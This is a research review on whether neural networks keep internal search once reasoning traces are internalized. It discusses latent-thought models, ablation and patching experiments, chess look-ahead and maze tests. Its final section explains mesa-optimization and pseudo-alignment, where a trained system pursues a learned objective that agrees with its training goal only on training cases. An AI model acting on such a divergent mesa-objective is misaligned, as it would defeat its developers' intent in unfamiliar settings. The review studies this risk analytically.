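*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion using a different training method, Latent-SFT. An encoder first compresses short stretches of a written solution into weighted averages of token vectors, and the language model then learns to produce these averages itself. Making the averages an explicit training target might prevent the collapse that affects Coconut.

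Llama-3.2-1B solved 52.4 per cent of grade-school word problems when it used about 13 continuous thoughts, compared with 49.4 per cent when it wrote about 70 tokens. Deng and colleagues also report that the thoughts support three to four reasoning paths on average.

To measure this, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem and lined up each solution's tokens with the thoughts. For every thought, they added up the probability it gave to the corresponding tokens of a solution. The solution's score is the average logarithm of these sums. The scores then give each solution m a share Pₘ, and the shares give an effective number of paths:

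Pₘ = exp(scoreₘ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)
N = exp(−Σₘ Pₘ log Pₘ)

N is 1 if one solution has the whole share and 2 if two solutions have equal shares. Deng and colleagues treat values above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning.

The averaging makes this threshold easy to pass. Suppose each of ten thoughts gives one solution twice as much probability as another. The average preserves the ratio of 2 to 1, so N is about 1.9 and the model appears to reason in parallel. Adding the log probabilities over the ten thoughts would give a ratio of 1,024 to 1 and an N of about 1.01. The reported number therefore describes the whole sequence and does not show that any single thought holds three or four paths.

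Different solutions to the same problem also share many tokens. In one problem, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses three and then four of them, and she sells the rest at $2 each. Her earnings can be calculated as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, or as 3 + 4 = 7 and (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. A thought that represents the numbers 3 and 4 could count towards both solutions even if the model is following only the first. Stronger compression puts more tokens into each thought, which may be why Deng and colleagues found that N rose with compression.

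This measure is not comparable with the one Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used. In ProsQA, the competing neighbours are different next steps, and a search has to reject the wrong ones, whereas the alternative solutions to a word problem are all correct. Deng and colleagues also report no test in which they remove or swap the thoughts. Their result is weak evidence that a fine-tuned language model explores several branches, though Latent-SFT may still preserve alternatives better than Coconut does. Training Latent-SFT on ProsQA and applying the same two tests would give a usable comparison.

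### Forcing the answer through the thoughts

A model that can answer directly from the problem gains little during training from encoding a search in its thoughts. Cheng and Zhang ruled out direct answers in one of their models, which reads the problem, produces six continuous thoughts, and then answers from those thoughts alone. They trained the four-layer model on 400,000 problems of three to six steps, without showing it any written paths.

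The model solved nearly all new problems of the same length. On problems of seven to twelve steps, it did slightly better than a second continuous-thought model that could still consult the problem, and both clearly beat models without continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues had found no benefit from continuous thoughts unless they removed the written steps in stages, but they began with a pretrained model and had only about 18,000 training problems. Cheng and Zhang's model was only 256 values wide, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' four-layer model scored 66.6 per cent at the same width, so the width a network needs evidently depends on its training.

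To test whether the search happened in the thoughts, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems that differed in where two edges led, which reversed the correct answer. They copied one thought from the second problem into the first and let the model compute the rest. If the changed edges were near the start, copying an early thought could switch the answer. If they were further from the start, only copying a later thought could do so. For eight-step problems with the change at step four, copying the most effective thought raised the share of switched answers by about 70 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in the model that still had access to the problem, and absent in one that used pause tokens.

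Cheng and Zhang traced much of this computation to eight of the network's 20 attention heads and MLPs. One head in the last layer finds edges by their first vertex and retrieves the second, and an MLP helps write the result into the next thought. This closely resembles the expansion step in Zhu and colleagues' construction, but a thought in the trained network can cover more than one step.

The evidence that the thoughts also hold side branches is weaker. Cheng and Zhang found that earlier thoughts correlated best with the set of all vertices near the start, and later thoughts with sets of vertices further away. But their swaps exchanged part of the correct path with part of a path unreachable from the start, so they did not test reachable branches that were dead ends. One could test this by letting the model compute its first thoughts on one graph, then changing the later edges so that a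 side branch leads to the other candidate. If the thoughts held that branch, the model should find the new answer.

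## How can a search-like pattern be told from a search that produces the answer?

Hao and colleagues inferred that Coconut performs a breadth-first search because the model's probabilities spread over several vertices and then narrowed to one. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, which covers both Coconut and CODI, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues tested this inference by training models that lacked some part of Coconut's method and checking whether the pattern disappeared. They also altered the continuous thoughts inside each model to measure how much its answers depended on them.

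### Models that lack one ingredient

They trained versions of GPT-2 separately on ProsQA's graph problems and on grade-school arithmetic, and compared Coconut and CODI with four controls:

- The no-feedback model keeps Coconut's format and its curriculum, the staged replacement of written steps by thoughts. But each thought position receives a learned placeholder instead of the previous hidden state.
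- The disturbed-curriculum model keeps the feedback, but in 30 per cent of training updates it practises a different stage from the scheduled one.
- The written-steps model learned the task with ordinary written steps.
- The original GPT-2 had no training on the task.

The last two models never learned to use thoughts, so Aswal and colleagues inserted thought positions and only read the results. On the graph task, they stopped each model after k thoughts, made it continue from the word "Every", and recorded the probability it gave each vertex k steps from the start. The table shows how often the top-ranked vertex led to the goal. Spread is 0 when one vertex has all the probability and 1 when all have equal shares.

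| Model | Top vertex leads to goal, after 1 thought | After 4 thoughts | Spread after 1 thought | After 4 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1% | 92.9% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| No feedback | 64.9% | 97.3% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Disturbed curriculum | 90.7% | 70.9% | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CODI | 64.4% | 78.6% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Written steps | 83.9% | 70.3% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Original GPT-2 | 68.8% | 57.7% | 0.33 | 0.40 |

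The no-feedback model showed the same apparent search as Coconut. Disturbing the curriculum reversed the pattern, even though the model still had feedback. It did best near the start and got worse with depth. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-1B, the no-feedback model again matched Coconut, but disturbing the curriculum did not reverse the pattern.

Feedback is therefore not what produces the pattern. It doesn't follow that neither model searches, because both could still do so within their layers.

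The probe itself may create much of the pattern, because it is applied one step deeper after each thought. Suppose a model has found the answer before its first thought and represents nothing else. The answer in ProsQA is usually about four steps from the start, so a probe of the first step would find almost no probability on the candidates, and a probe of the fourth would find a lot. In both Coconut and the no-feedback model, the candidates' combined probability after one thought rounds to 0.00, so the early spread shows only how less than 1 per cent of the probability is divided. This explanation also fits Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' finding that the final answer dominates from the first thought. Probing every depth after every thought would test this explanation.

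Another result supports the same conclusion. On the graph task, predicting that each of Coconut's thoughts would equal the previous one explained 99 per cent of the variation in the thoughts. If the thoughts had encoded a growing set of vertices, they should have changed more from one to the next. On arithmetic, the same prediction did worse than guessing the average thought.

In arithmetic, too, readable intermediate results can be misleading. Decoding the thoughts produced a correct intermediate result at 62.1 per cent of positions in the no-feedback model, compared with 41.5 per cent in CODI, but the no-feedback model solved only 26.4 per cent of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8 per cent.

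Matched controls can also support a claim of search. Cheng and Zhang found variables related to search in their continuous-thought models but no comparable match in models that answered directly, wrote their steps or used pause tokens. They trained these models from scratch, without Coconut's curriculum, so their result is compatible with the GPT-2 result.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, looked for breadth-first search by having a version of Coconut produce between one and five thoughts on an arithmetic problem, then sampling 100 written continuations. As the number of thoughts increased, the average number of distinct next steps rose from 18.8 to 20.4, then fell to 15.8. They argue that breadth-first search would keep accumulating possibilities, so the model must be pruning some. But a model that gives similar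 probabilities to many next steps would also produce many different continuations without searching, so the count is weak evidence of either search or pruning.

### What happened when the thoughts were removed

Aswal and colleagues next deleted all the thoughts from the trained models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
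|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| No feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut needed its thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph task, where it had appeared to search. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) give two possible explanations for an answer that stays the same with fewer thoughts. The task may be too easy to need them, or the method's benefit may come from its training rather than from the extra forward passes.

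The disturbed-curriculum model did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, and it may have done so by writing out its steps instead. When Cui and colleagues mixed earlier stages into Coconut's training, the model wrote the remaining steps as text when given fewer thoughts. The disturbed-curriculum model also practised earlier stages. If it too began writing its steps, its accuracy should have moved towards that of the written-steps model, which was 41.9 per cent on arithmetic and 79.0 per cent on graphs, and it did so on both tasks. If so, the experiment swapped one form of reasoning for another. Checking the model's outputs would show whether this happened.

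### A loss of accuracy does not show what the thoughts contained

Coconut's fall from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent shows that it needs something in the thought positions. It might need their particular content, or only vectors like those in its training.

*CALR* (2026) describes a system called Render-of-Thought whose accuracy depended on having thoughts, but not on those thoughts containing information about the problem. Removing or randomizing the thoughts cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01. Replacing them with thoughts from a different problem gave 0.42, and using the same thoughts for every problem gave 0.43.

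Swapping thoughts between problems is therefore a better test of their content than deleting them. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, Coconut's accuracy was 60.9 per cent before the swap and 61.0 per cent after it. Swapping written steps lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent. The Coconut swap still changed 17.9 per cent of the answers, so the thoughts had some influence that is not visible in the accuracy figures. However, Zhang and colleagues had trained the models on logic puzzles, so the thoughts may have been of little use for general-knowledge questions.

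Random noise is harder to interpret than a swap. Cui and colleagues added very strong noise to models' thoughts just before the answer. The accuracy of Coconut, built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, stayed at 99.4 per cent on ProsQA but fell from 37.0 to 20.6 per cent on arithmetic. The same noise in a written step reduced ProsQA accuracy from 90.6 to 0.4 per cent. Guessing between the two candidates would give about 50 per cent, so the noise must have disrupted the model's output as well as its reasoning. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much more a model relies on written steps than on thoughts.

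Replacements that don't lower accuracy are easier to interpret. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tests four models that use continuous thoughts to answer questions about images. For each model, at least one uninformative replacement for those thoughts left accuracy roughly the same. One such replacement is enough to show that the model can reach that accuracy without the original content, even if other replacements lower it.

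Training can make a model more dependent on its thoughts. Cui and colleagues also tested CoLaR, which trains each thought to match an average of several written tokens' vectors. On ProsQA, noise reduced the Llama version's accuracy from 98.2 to 60.9 per cent. But CoLaR's thoughts seemed to leave fewer possibilities open. With GPT-2, 100 sampled answers to an arithmetic problem contained an average of 3.2 different results, compared with 15.8 for the modified Coconut. Forcing a planner to use its thoughts might therefore make it less likely to hold several branches in them.

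### A component can matter even if the model survives without it

An ablation can miss a component's role if another component can take its place. Liang and Pan found this kind of redundancy among CODI's thoughts on problems with two updates. When they blocked the answer position from attending to any of the six thoughts or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. Restoring access to any one of the first four thoughts recovered most of the loss, so an experiment that removed only one of those four could easily have missed its role.

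To measure influence while the thoughts are still present, Aswal and colleagues patched hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on a second problem with a different answer, and checked how far the output returned to that of the first. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token w, they used the standard distance

D(P, Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

and defined recovery as

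recovery = 1 − D(P₁, P_patched) / D(P₁, P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the outputs of the two unaltered runs. A recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restored the first output, and 0 means that it had no effect. For Coconut on the graph task, the average distance was 15.3 before patching. It fell to 14.2 when the patch covered all the thoughts and to 1.6 when it covered the whole prompt. The average distances for the other cases give these recoveries:

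| Task and model | Patching the whole prompt | Patching all thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, Coconut | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Graph, disturbed curriculum | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic, Coconut | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Arithmetic, disturbed curriculum | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Arithmetic, CODI | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic, no feedback | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The disturbed-curriculum model shows why removal and patching measure different things. Deleting the model's thoughts improved its arithmetic, but the thoughts strongly affected its output when they were present. Someone who saw only the deletion result might have concluded that they had no effect on its output.

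The low recovery on the graph task is good evidence that the thoughts do not carry the answer's name, but weaker evidence about search. The second problem will usually have a different pair of candidate categories. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the model gets the answer only by comparing the thoughts with the question's two candidates, so copying the thoughts into a question with other candidates would not restore the first answer, even though the thoughts contain a complete search. Cheng and Zhang's swaps avoid this difficulty because their paired problems differ only in where two edges lead.

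### Influence in a few directions

Aswal and colleagues calculated how small changes to each thought in GPT-2 would affect the model's error on the correct answer. They then kept the smallest set of directions in the 768-dimensional space of thoughts that accounted for 95 per cent of this sensitivity. For Coconut, this set contained about 12 directions on the graph task and 127 on arithmetic.

Deleting only those parts of the thoughts reduced Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 35.7 to 9.2 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 34.6 per cent. The same targeted deletion reduced the disturbed-curriculum model's accuracy from 30.8 to 9.9 per cent, although deleting its thoughts entirely had raised its accuracy. Evidently, damaged thoughts can reduce a model's accuracy even when it performs well without any thoughts.

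On the graph task, deleting the sensitive directions or multiplying them by five changed none of Coconut's answers. Multiplying them by 50 changed 17.2 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that calling thoughts either "used" or "bypassed" is too simple. The arithmetic results support this well. The graph result is weaker evidence, because it shows that later computation can respond to these directions when they are greatly amplified, but not that it does so in normal use.

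The disturbed-curriculum model is an exception to this concentration on the graph task. Multiplying random directions by ten changed all of its answers, while multiplying the sensitive directions by ten changed 43.6 per cent of them.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also reports that some thoughts influence answers more than others. Setting a single thought to zero changed roughly 10 to 20 per cent of arithmetic answers in several models, and in some of them the middle thoughts mattered most. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed less than 10 per cent of answers. Averaging over all the thoughts, or over both tasks, would hide these differences.

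### Tests for a planner trained on search traces

These experiments suggest how to examine a planner such as Dualformer after training has removed its search traces. The planner and its controls should have the same architecture and, as far as possible, the same accuracy, because a more accurate model may represent the problem better for reasons unrelated to search.

| Test | If the result is positive | If the result is negative |
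|---|---|---|
| Compare with a solution-only model | The pattern appears only in the trace-trained planner, so training on traces produced it | The pattern appears in both, so traces are not needed for it, though both models may search |
| Compare with a model trained on shuffled traces, each from another problem | Only correct traces produce the pattern, so their content mattered | Longer outputs or extra training may explain the pattern |
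| Probe for rejected branches before the planner chooses | The hidden states contain information about alternatives | The network does not represent them in a form this probe can read |
| Edit the value of a rejected branch | The planner's choice changes as a comparison of values predicts, so it uses that value | The planner does not use the value, or it has another copy that the edit missed |
| Increase the depth of the problems | Evidence from further away still changes the branch's value, so the planner looks beyond local cues | The planner has reached its limit or relies on a cue, but it may still search at smaller depths |

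The probe alone cannot show that the alternatives could still be chosen. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports that on yes/no questions, the model's output scores favoured one answer long before the last thought, yet a probe found considerable support for the other answer until then. A probe could likewise still detect a rejected branch after it had stopped affecting the plan.

Editing the value is more informative, provided the edit does not copy a finished decision. Suppose S has two neighbours, A and B, and the lowest-cost route to the goal costs 5 through A and 3 through B, so the planner chooses B. In a second problem, the costs are 2 through A and 1 through B, so it again chooses B. An experimenter then copies only the hidden state that represents A's cost from the second problem into the first. A planner that compares costs now has 2 for A and 3 for B, so it should choose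 A.

Neither original run chose A, so a copied decision could not produce this result. Repeating the edit with other costs would make the test stricter. The choice should switch when A's cost drops below 3, or below 4 if B's cost is changed to 4. Copying the cost of a vertex that S cannot reach should have no effect.

A planner could still pass by scoring each neighbour from a local cue and picking the best one. To check for this with the depth test, the experimenter would change an edge several steps beyond A, keep the number of edges at each vertex the same, and see whether the value for A changes. If the network works through the branch layer by layer, changes further away should affect that value in later layers.

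The answers to the puzzles also have to depend on distant steps. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic chains, early values became unreadable partly because later updates erased their effect on the answer. Liang and Pan confirmed this explanation with chains of simple functions, in which they controlled how many steps lost information. A similar loss could occur in a planning puzzle if most routes were equally good, since keeping track of their differences would not improve the network's answer.

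Testing only the finished planner could miss the point at which a search disappears. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracks how strongly a model's answers respond to changes in its reasoning throughout training. Responsiveness fell when continuous thoughts replaced the last written steps. Three-step problems lost the most at the stage that removed their third step, while longer problems lost less because they still had some written steps. Delaying that stage by six passes through the data delayed the fall by the same amount. Supervising the thoughts directly did not prevent the fall, but it left the final score at 0.30 instead of 0.10. An equivalent test for a planner would repeat the value edit after each stage of trace removal. If the edit worked while the traces were present but not after they were gone, the planner would have lost the comparison during internalization.

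## When do direct heuristics displace search?

Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, found that the Sudoku solver CoLT solves its puzzles without searching, even though it has every part that a search needs. CoLT keeps a list of possible digits for each blank cell. A small transformer crosses digits off these lists and never puts one back. When it can't cross off any more, the solver picks a cell and tries one of the remaining digits. If that leads to a contradiction, the solver backtracks and tries another. An ordinary program checks every finished grid, so the solver outputs either a correct solution or nothing.

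Komissarov first tested 180 puzzles on a 6 × 6 grid with 20 clues. A single pass of the network left exactly one digit in every blank cell, so no search was needed, and all 180 solutions were correct. On 180 harder puzzles with 14 clues, Komissarov compared backtracking with starting again after each contradiction.

| | Start again | Backtrack and remember wrong grids |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 137 | 137 |
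| Wrong grids completed along the way | 74,864 | 50 |

Backtracking avoided much wasted work but solved no additional puzzles. Choosing the next cell at random, by a standard rule or by a learned rule made no difference either. The network's first pass had eliminated a digit that the solution needed in all 43 failures and in none of the 137 successes. Because the solver never restores a digit, searching could not correct the mistake. Two more training runs showed the same perfect split between failures and successes.

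The mistakes depended on which digits a puzzle used, although the rules of Sudoku treat all digits alike. When Komissarov ran the network under four random relabellings of the digits and crossed off only what all four runs agreed on, the solver got all 180 puzzles right. Repeating the pass without relabelling removed none of the mistakes. On 9 × 9 puzzles with 25 clues, shuffling the digits during training raised accuracy from below 1 per cent to 96.5 per cent.

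Komissarov calls the one-pass solution amortization, but it may not be a direct heuristic in the sense used here. The network applies its four layers ten times in each pass, so it could carry out a long chain of deductions. On 9 × 9 boards, a size it had not trained on, a version of the network was reliable mainly when the digits already placed ruled a candidate out. Only a third of its other eliminations were right. The 6 × 6 puzzles also rarely needed search. An exact program that applies the rules typically solved them without guessing a digit, even those with 14 clues. The study is therefore good evidence that search goes unused when deduction is enough, but it does not show a shortcut replacing a search that the puzzle needed.

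The training target also encouraged the network to finish at once. For a puzzle with one solution, the network is trained to cross off every wrong digit immediately, including those that only a long argument could rule out. Komissarov suggests using targets that include only what follows within a few steps.

### Where search begins to matter

Komissarov expected search to help when one pass cannot determine the answer, and tested this by having the solver colour 40-vertex graphs with three colours so that no two neighbours match. If no vertex is coloured in advance, swapping two colours in any solution gives another solution. Every vertex can therefore have any of the three colours, and the network cannot rule any out until the solver colours a vertex.

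On graphs where vertices had three neighbours on average, the first pass settled only 1.4 per cent of the vertices. Backtracking now beat starting again in all three training runs, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. This supports the prediction only modestly, because accuracy ranged from 5 to 32 per cent across runs.

Search also helped only when the network was competent. On graphs averaging 3.5 or more neighbours per node, the solver coloured none, although an ordinary backtracking program solved each in about a millisecond. At four neighbours, giving the solver twelve times as much search raised its success rate from zero to at most 1.9 per cent. Training on four times as many sample solutions per graph raised it to about 15 per cent.

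### Look-ahead in a chess network

In CoLT, a program outside the network carries out the search. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero also runs its search outside the network, but the network plays well without it, choosing a move in a single forward pass. The network learned by predicting how often a search had visited each possible move, so it trained on the results of search without seeing the lines of play the search had tried.

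Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and a white rook then gives checkmate. The network has a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether it used information about the rook's later move. They changed the board slightly so that the sacrifice was no longer the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the resulting hidden states into its run on the original board, one square at a time.

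Copying the state of the square where the player's second move would land strongly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move, on average by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. No other square had nearly as much influence, except the altered square and the first move's destination. A probe also identified the second move's destination 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy of the network. These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions.

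Search requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, so it evidently represents more than one. However, it might fall back on the second line without having compared the two. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but traces of the seventh were faint and the results varied greatly with the type of puzzle.

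### A solution found and then overridden

A network can find the winning move through look-ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer ranked the winning move first but the network's final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected under the same rules. In about 46 per cent of the puzzles where it dropped the winning move, that move led to checkmate.

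A middle layer may have found some of these moves by luck rather than by looking ahead, because earlier layers tend to favour attacking moves and 77 per cent of the overridden moves were checks. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used. The square of the later move again had an unusually large influence, and a probe could identify that move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

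They also removed a single attention link that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. They used puzzles where look-ahead was evident and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the link knocked the winning move out of first place in 29.9 per cent of them. In those puzzles, at least, the network depended on look-ahead to find the solution before the last layer discarded that solution.

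The network usually replaced a sacrifice with a quieter move, which suggested that late layers favour safe play. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by shifting the hidden states after a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the overridden solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before.

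With the shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The shift must therefore do more than remove an override, perhaps by making the network favour riskier choices in general. The result supports the idea that a preference for safety contributes, but the 71.7 per cent figure probably overstates how precisely the experiment identified the cause.

The training objective did not reward these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the overridden puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. In ordinary play, the last layer raises the network's rating from about 1,670 to 2,268. A preference that helps in most games evidently carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

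A search may thus persist inside a network without determining its output. After training removes a planner's explicit search traces, the planner may find the right route in its middle layers but still output a bad one. Later computation can also correct a shortcut. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that first selects an answer because of a superficial resemblance, then discards it in later steps. Finding a heuristic or a search at one stage therefore does not show which will determine the output.

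### When known facts do not combine

A network may also fail because it cannot chain steps that it can do separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two of them. This is like learning that Ann's teacher is Bob and Bob's employer is Carol, then naming the employer of Ann's teacher. The training questions left out 2,000 of the facts, though the network learned each of them individually.

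The network could learn to use one of these 2,000 facts as the first step of a new question but not as the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which layers do each step. The network has identified Bob by about the fifth layer, so the upper layers have to look up Bob's employer from a hidden state instead of the word "Bob". But when the network learned Bob's employer as a single fact, its lower layers looked it up and its upper layers only turned the result into an output.

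Making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four largely solved the problem. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97 per cent when only the second fact was one of the 2,000, and to 84 per cent when both were. This supports the explanation, because sharing weights made the same lookup available at both stages. A maze planner is less affected because every layer can read the map from the prompt, but several layers still have to learn how to follow a connection.

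The network in this experiment lacked part of the search procedure; no heuristic had displaced search. Either problem can cause similarly poor accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim about unreliable computation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model trained for mathematics, solved 61 per cent of 500 grade-school problems, but they rated only 18.4 per cent of its correct answers as the product of stable, faithful reasoning. This is very weak evidence of shortcuts, because the rating measures little of the reasoning. One part of the rating counts the layers where the change in the size of the hidden states is in the top quarter. In a 28-layer network, that count is seven whatever the model is doing, and the average was exactly seven both with and without written steps.

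### Which causes does the evidence support?

The best-supported cause is a prompt that contains clues to the answer. Maltoni and Ferrara's network lost much of its accuracy when they removed a statistical clue from its trees. Pan and colleagues report in their survey that removing direct associations between question and answer cut performance on factual questions by nearly a factor of three. Still, networks do not always rely on such clues. An incoming-edge cue misled Cheng and Zhang's pause-token model but had much less effect on their models that fed back hidden states, although all were trained on the same graphs.

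Some kinds of regularity in training problems can discourage heuristics, although regularity is also often blamed for them. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* describes a 12-layer network trained on chains of additions and subtractions. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the network learned to compute step by step. It solved nearly 90 per cent of seven-step problems after training on no more than five steps. When the order varied, it learned to combine the numbers without working out the variables. This method works for a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, where c is 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, but fails if the middle equation is b = 3 − a. On five-step problems presented in order, one equation of this kind reduced accuracy from 92 to 20 per cent.

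About a quarter of the steps in the training data had this form, so the data included many cases in which the network's shortcut failed. Counterexamples are evidently not enough if the proper procedure is too hard to learn. The fixed order made that procedure easier to learn, since each step needed only the result just before it. But regularity is harmful when it lets a network predict the answer without the procedure, as in Kim, He and colleagues' random graphs, which seldom required looking far ahead.

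Limited depth rules out a long serial search, but it doesn't explain most of the shortcuts described so far, since the six-layer networks of Kim, He and colleagues could look far ahead after suitable training. The two-hop result suggests that it also matters whether the right layers have learned the right routine. Adding layers would help only if training taught the network to use them.

There is less evidence on the effect of pressure for short outputs. Tsilivis and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar data fell as training removed written steps. That would fit a shift towards shortcuts, but their task, computing running totals, had no branches to search. CoLT's network finished in one pass without any length penalty, because it was trained to produce the whole solution at once. Researchers could isolate the effect by training the same planner with and without a length penalty and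 comparing the two versions on mazes that simple rules cannot solve.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that pretraining may push a language model to settle on one continuation too early. In Leela, habits learned from ordinary data can override a computed answer. Sandmann and colleagues also point to language models in which false examples in the prompt override a correct answer that can be read from the middle layers. But shortcuts don't require pretraining, since the networks Cheng and Zhang trained from scratch also used them.

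### A maze with a misleading first move

A pair of mazes can show that a planner relies on a direct heuristic. In both mazes below, the planner starts at S and must reach G, and # marks a wall. The only difference is that one wall has moved from the bottom corridor to the top one.

```
    maze 1             maze 2

# # # # # # #      # # # # # # #
# . . . . . #      # . . # . . #
# . # # # . #      # . # # # . #
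# S . . # G #      # S . . . G #
# # # # # # #      # # # # # # #
```

If we ignore the walls, the square to the right of S is three squares from G, and the square above S is five away. A planner that always moves to the square nearest G therefore goes right. This is correct in maze 2 but leads to a dead end in maze 1, where the only route goes up and around. In maze 1, A* would also explore the two squares on the right first, but it would then explore the upper corridor and return a plan that starts by moving up.

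The mazes are identical within two steps of S. Any fixed rule that uses only those squares and the position of G gives the same first move in both, so it gets one of them wrong. Such a rule would score 50 per cent if each maze were scored separately, but zero if a success required solving both. A rule that checks the bottom row for a wall would still pass, so a full test needs winding corridors of different lengths, with the decisive wall in many places.

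The mazes should also resemble the training mazes in size, number of walls and length of route. Otherwise a failure might only show that the planner cannot handle unfamiliar mazes, as with the Dualformer that solved none of the emptier ones. Mirror images of the mazes would be a further check, as relabelled digits were in Sudoku. If the planner solves a maze but fails its mirror image, its method depends on something other than which squares connect.

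If the planner goes right in maze 1, the next step is to use the logit lens to read its preferred first move after each layer. If it prefers "up" in the middle layers but "right" by the end, that would suggest an override like Leela's. If it prefers "right" throughout, a direct heuristic is more likely, although the planner may still be searching in a way the logit lens cannot read.

Solving both mazes would rule out the simple rule but would not prove that the planner searches. It might instead trace a path back from G, which in maze 1 reaches S without entering the dead end. The earlier test of editing a rejected branch's value could distinguish these two possibilities. If the planner compares the branches, making the dead end look like a short route to G should change its first move from up to right.

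## What does persistence or collapse imply for hidden mesa-optimization?

A planner that changed its move in this test would be comparing branches, and so would meet the first of two conditions in the original definition of a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and if it represents that function explicitly.

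Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimizer and the training objective the base objective. If the trained network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its outputs is its mesa-objective.

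Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the computation inside it, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

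Programmers choose the base objective but can't directly choose the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their outputs, so it can produce a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective only on the training problems. In one example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to head for doors or for red things, and its behaviour would look the same either way until it entered a maze where the doors were blue and other objects were red. If it then went to the red objects, Hubinger and colleagues would call it pseudo-aligned.

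### What a shorter trace saves

Whether training produces a searching network depends partly on where the work of finding good actions is cheaper. The base optimizer can do the work in advance by tuning heuristics, or the network can do it afresh for each problem. Hubinger and colleagues model the trade-off by choosing the x that maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x

where P is the total optimization power available in training, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of candidates). The network itself applies x bits to each problem, and building a network that can do so costs f(x) bits of training. Training has to spread what is left over N kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy, while the network can spend all of x on the problem in front of it.

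Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², with numbers chosen only for illustration. With N = 20 kinds of problem, the best x is 1, which raises the total per problem from 50 bits to 50.5. With N = 200, the best x is 10, which doubles the total from 5 bits to 10. Search therefore helps more when problems are more varied. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and few real tasks need a completely new policy for each kind of problem.

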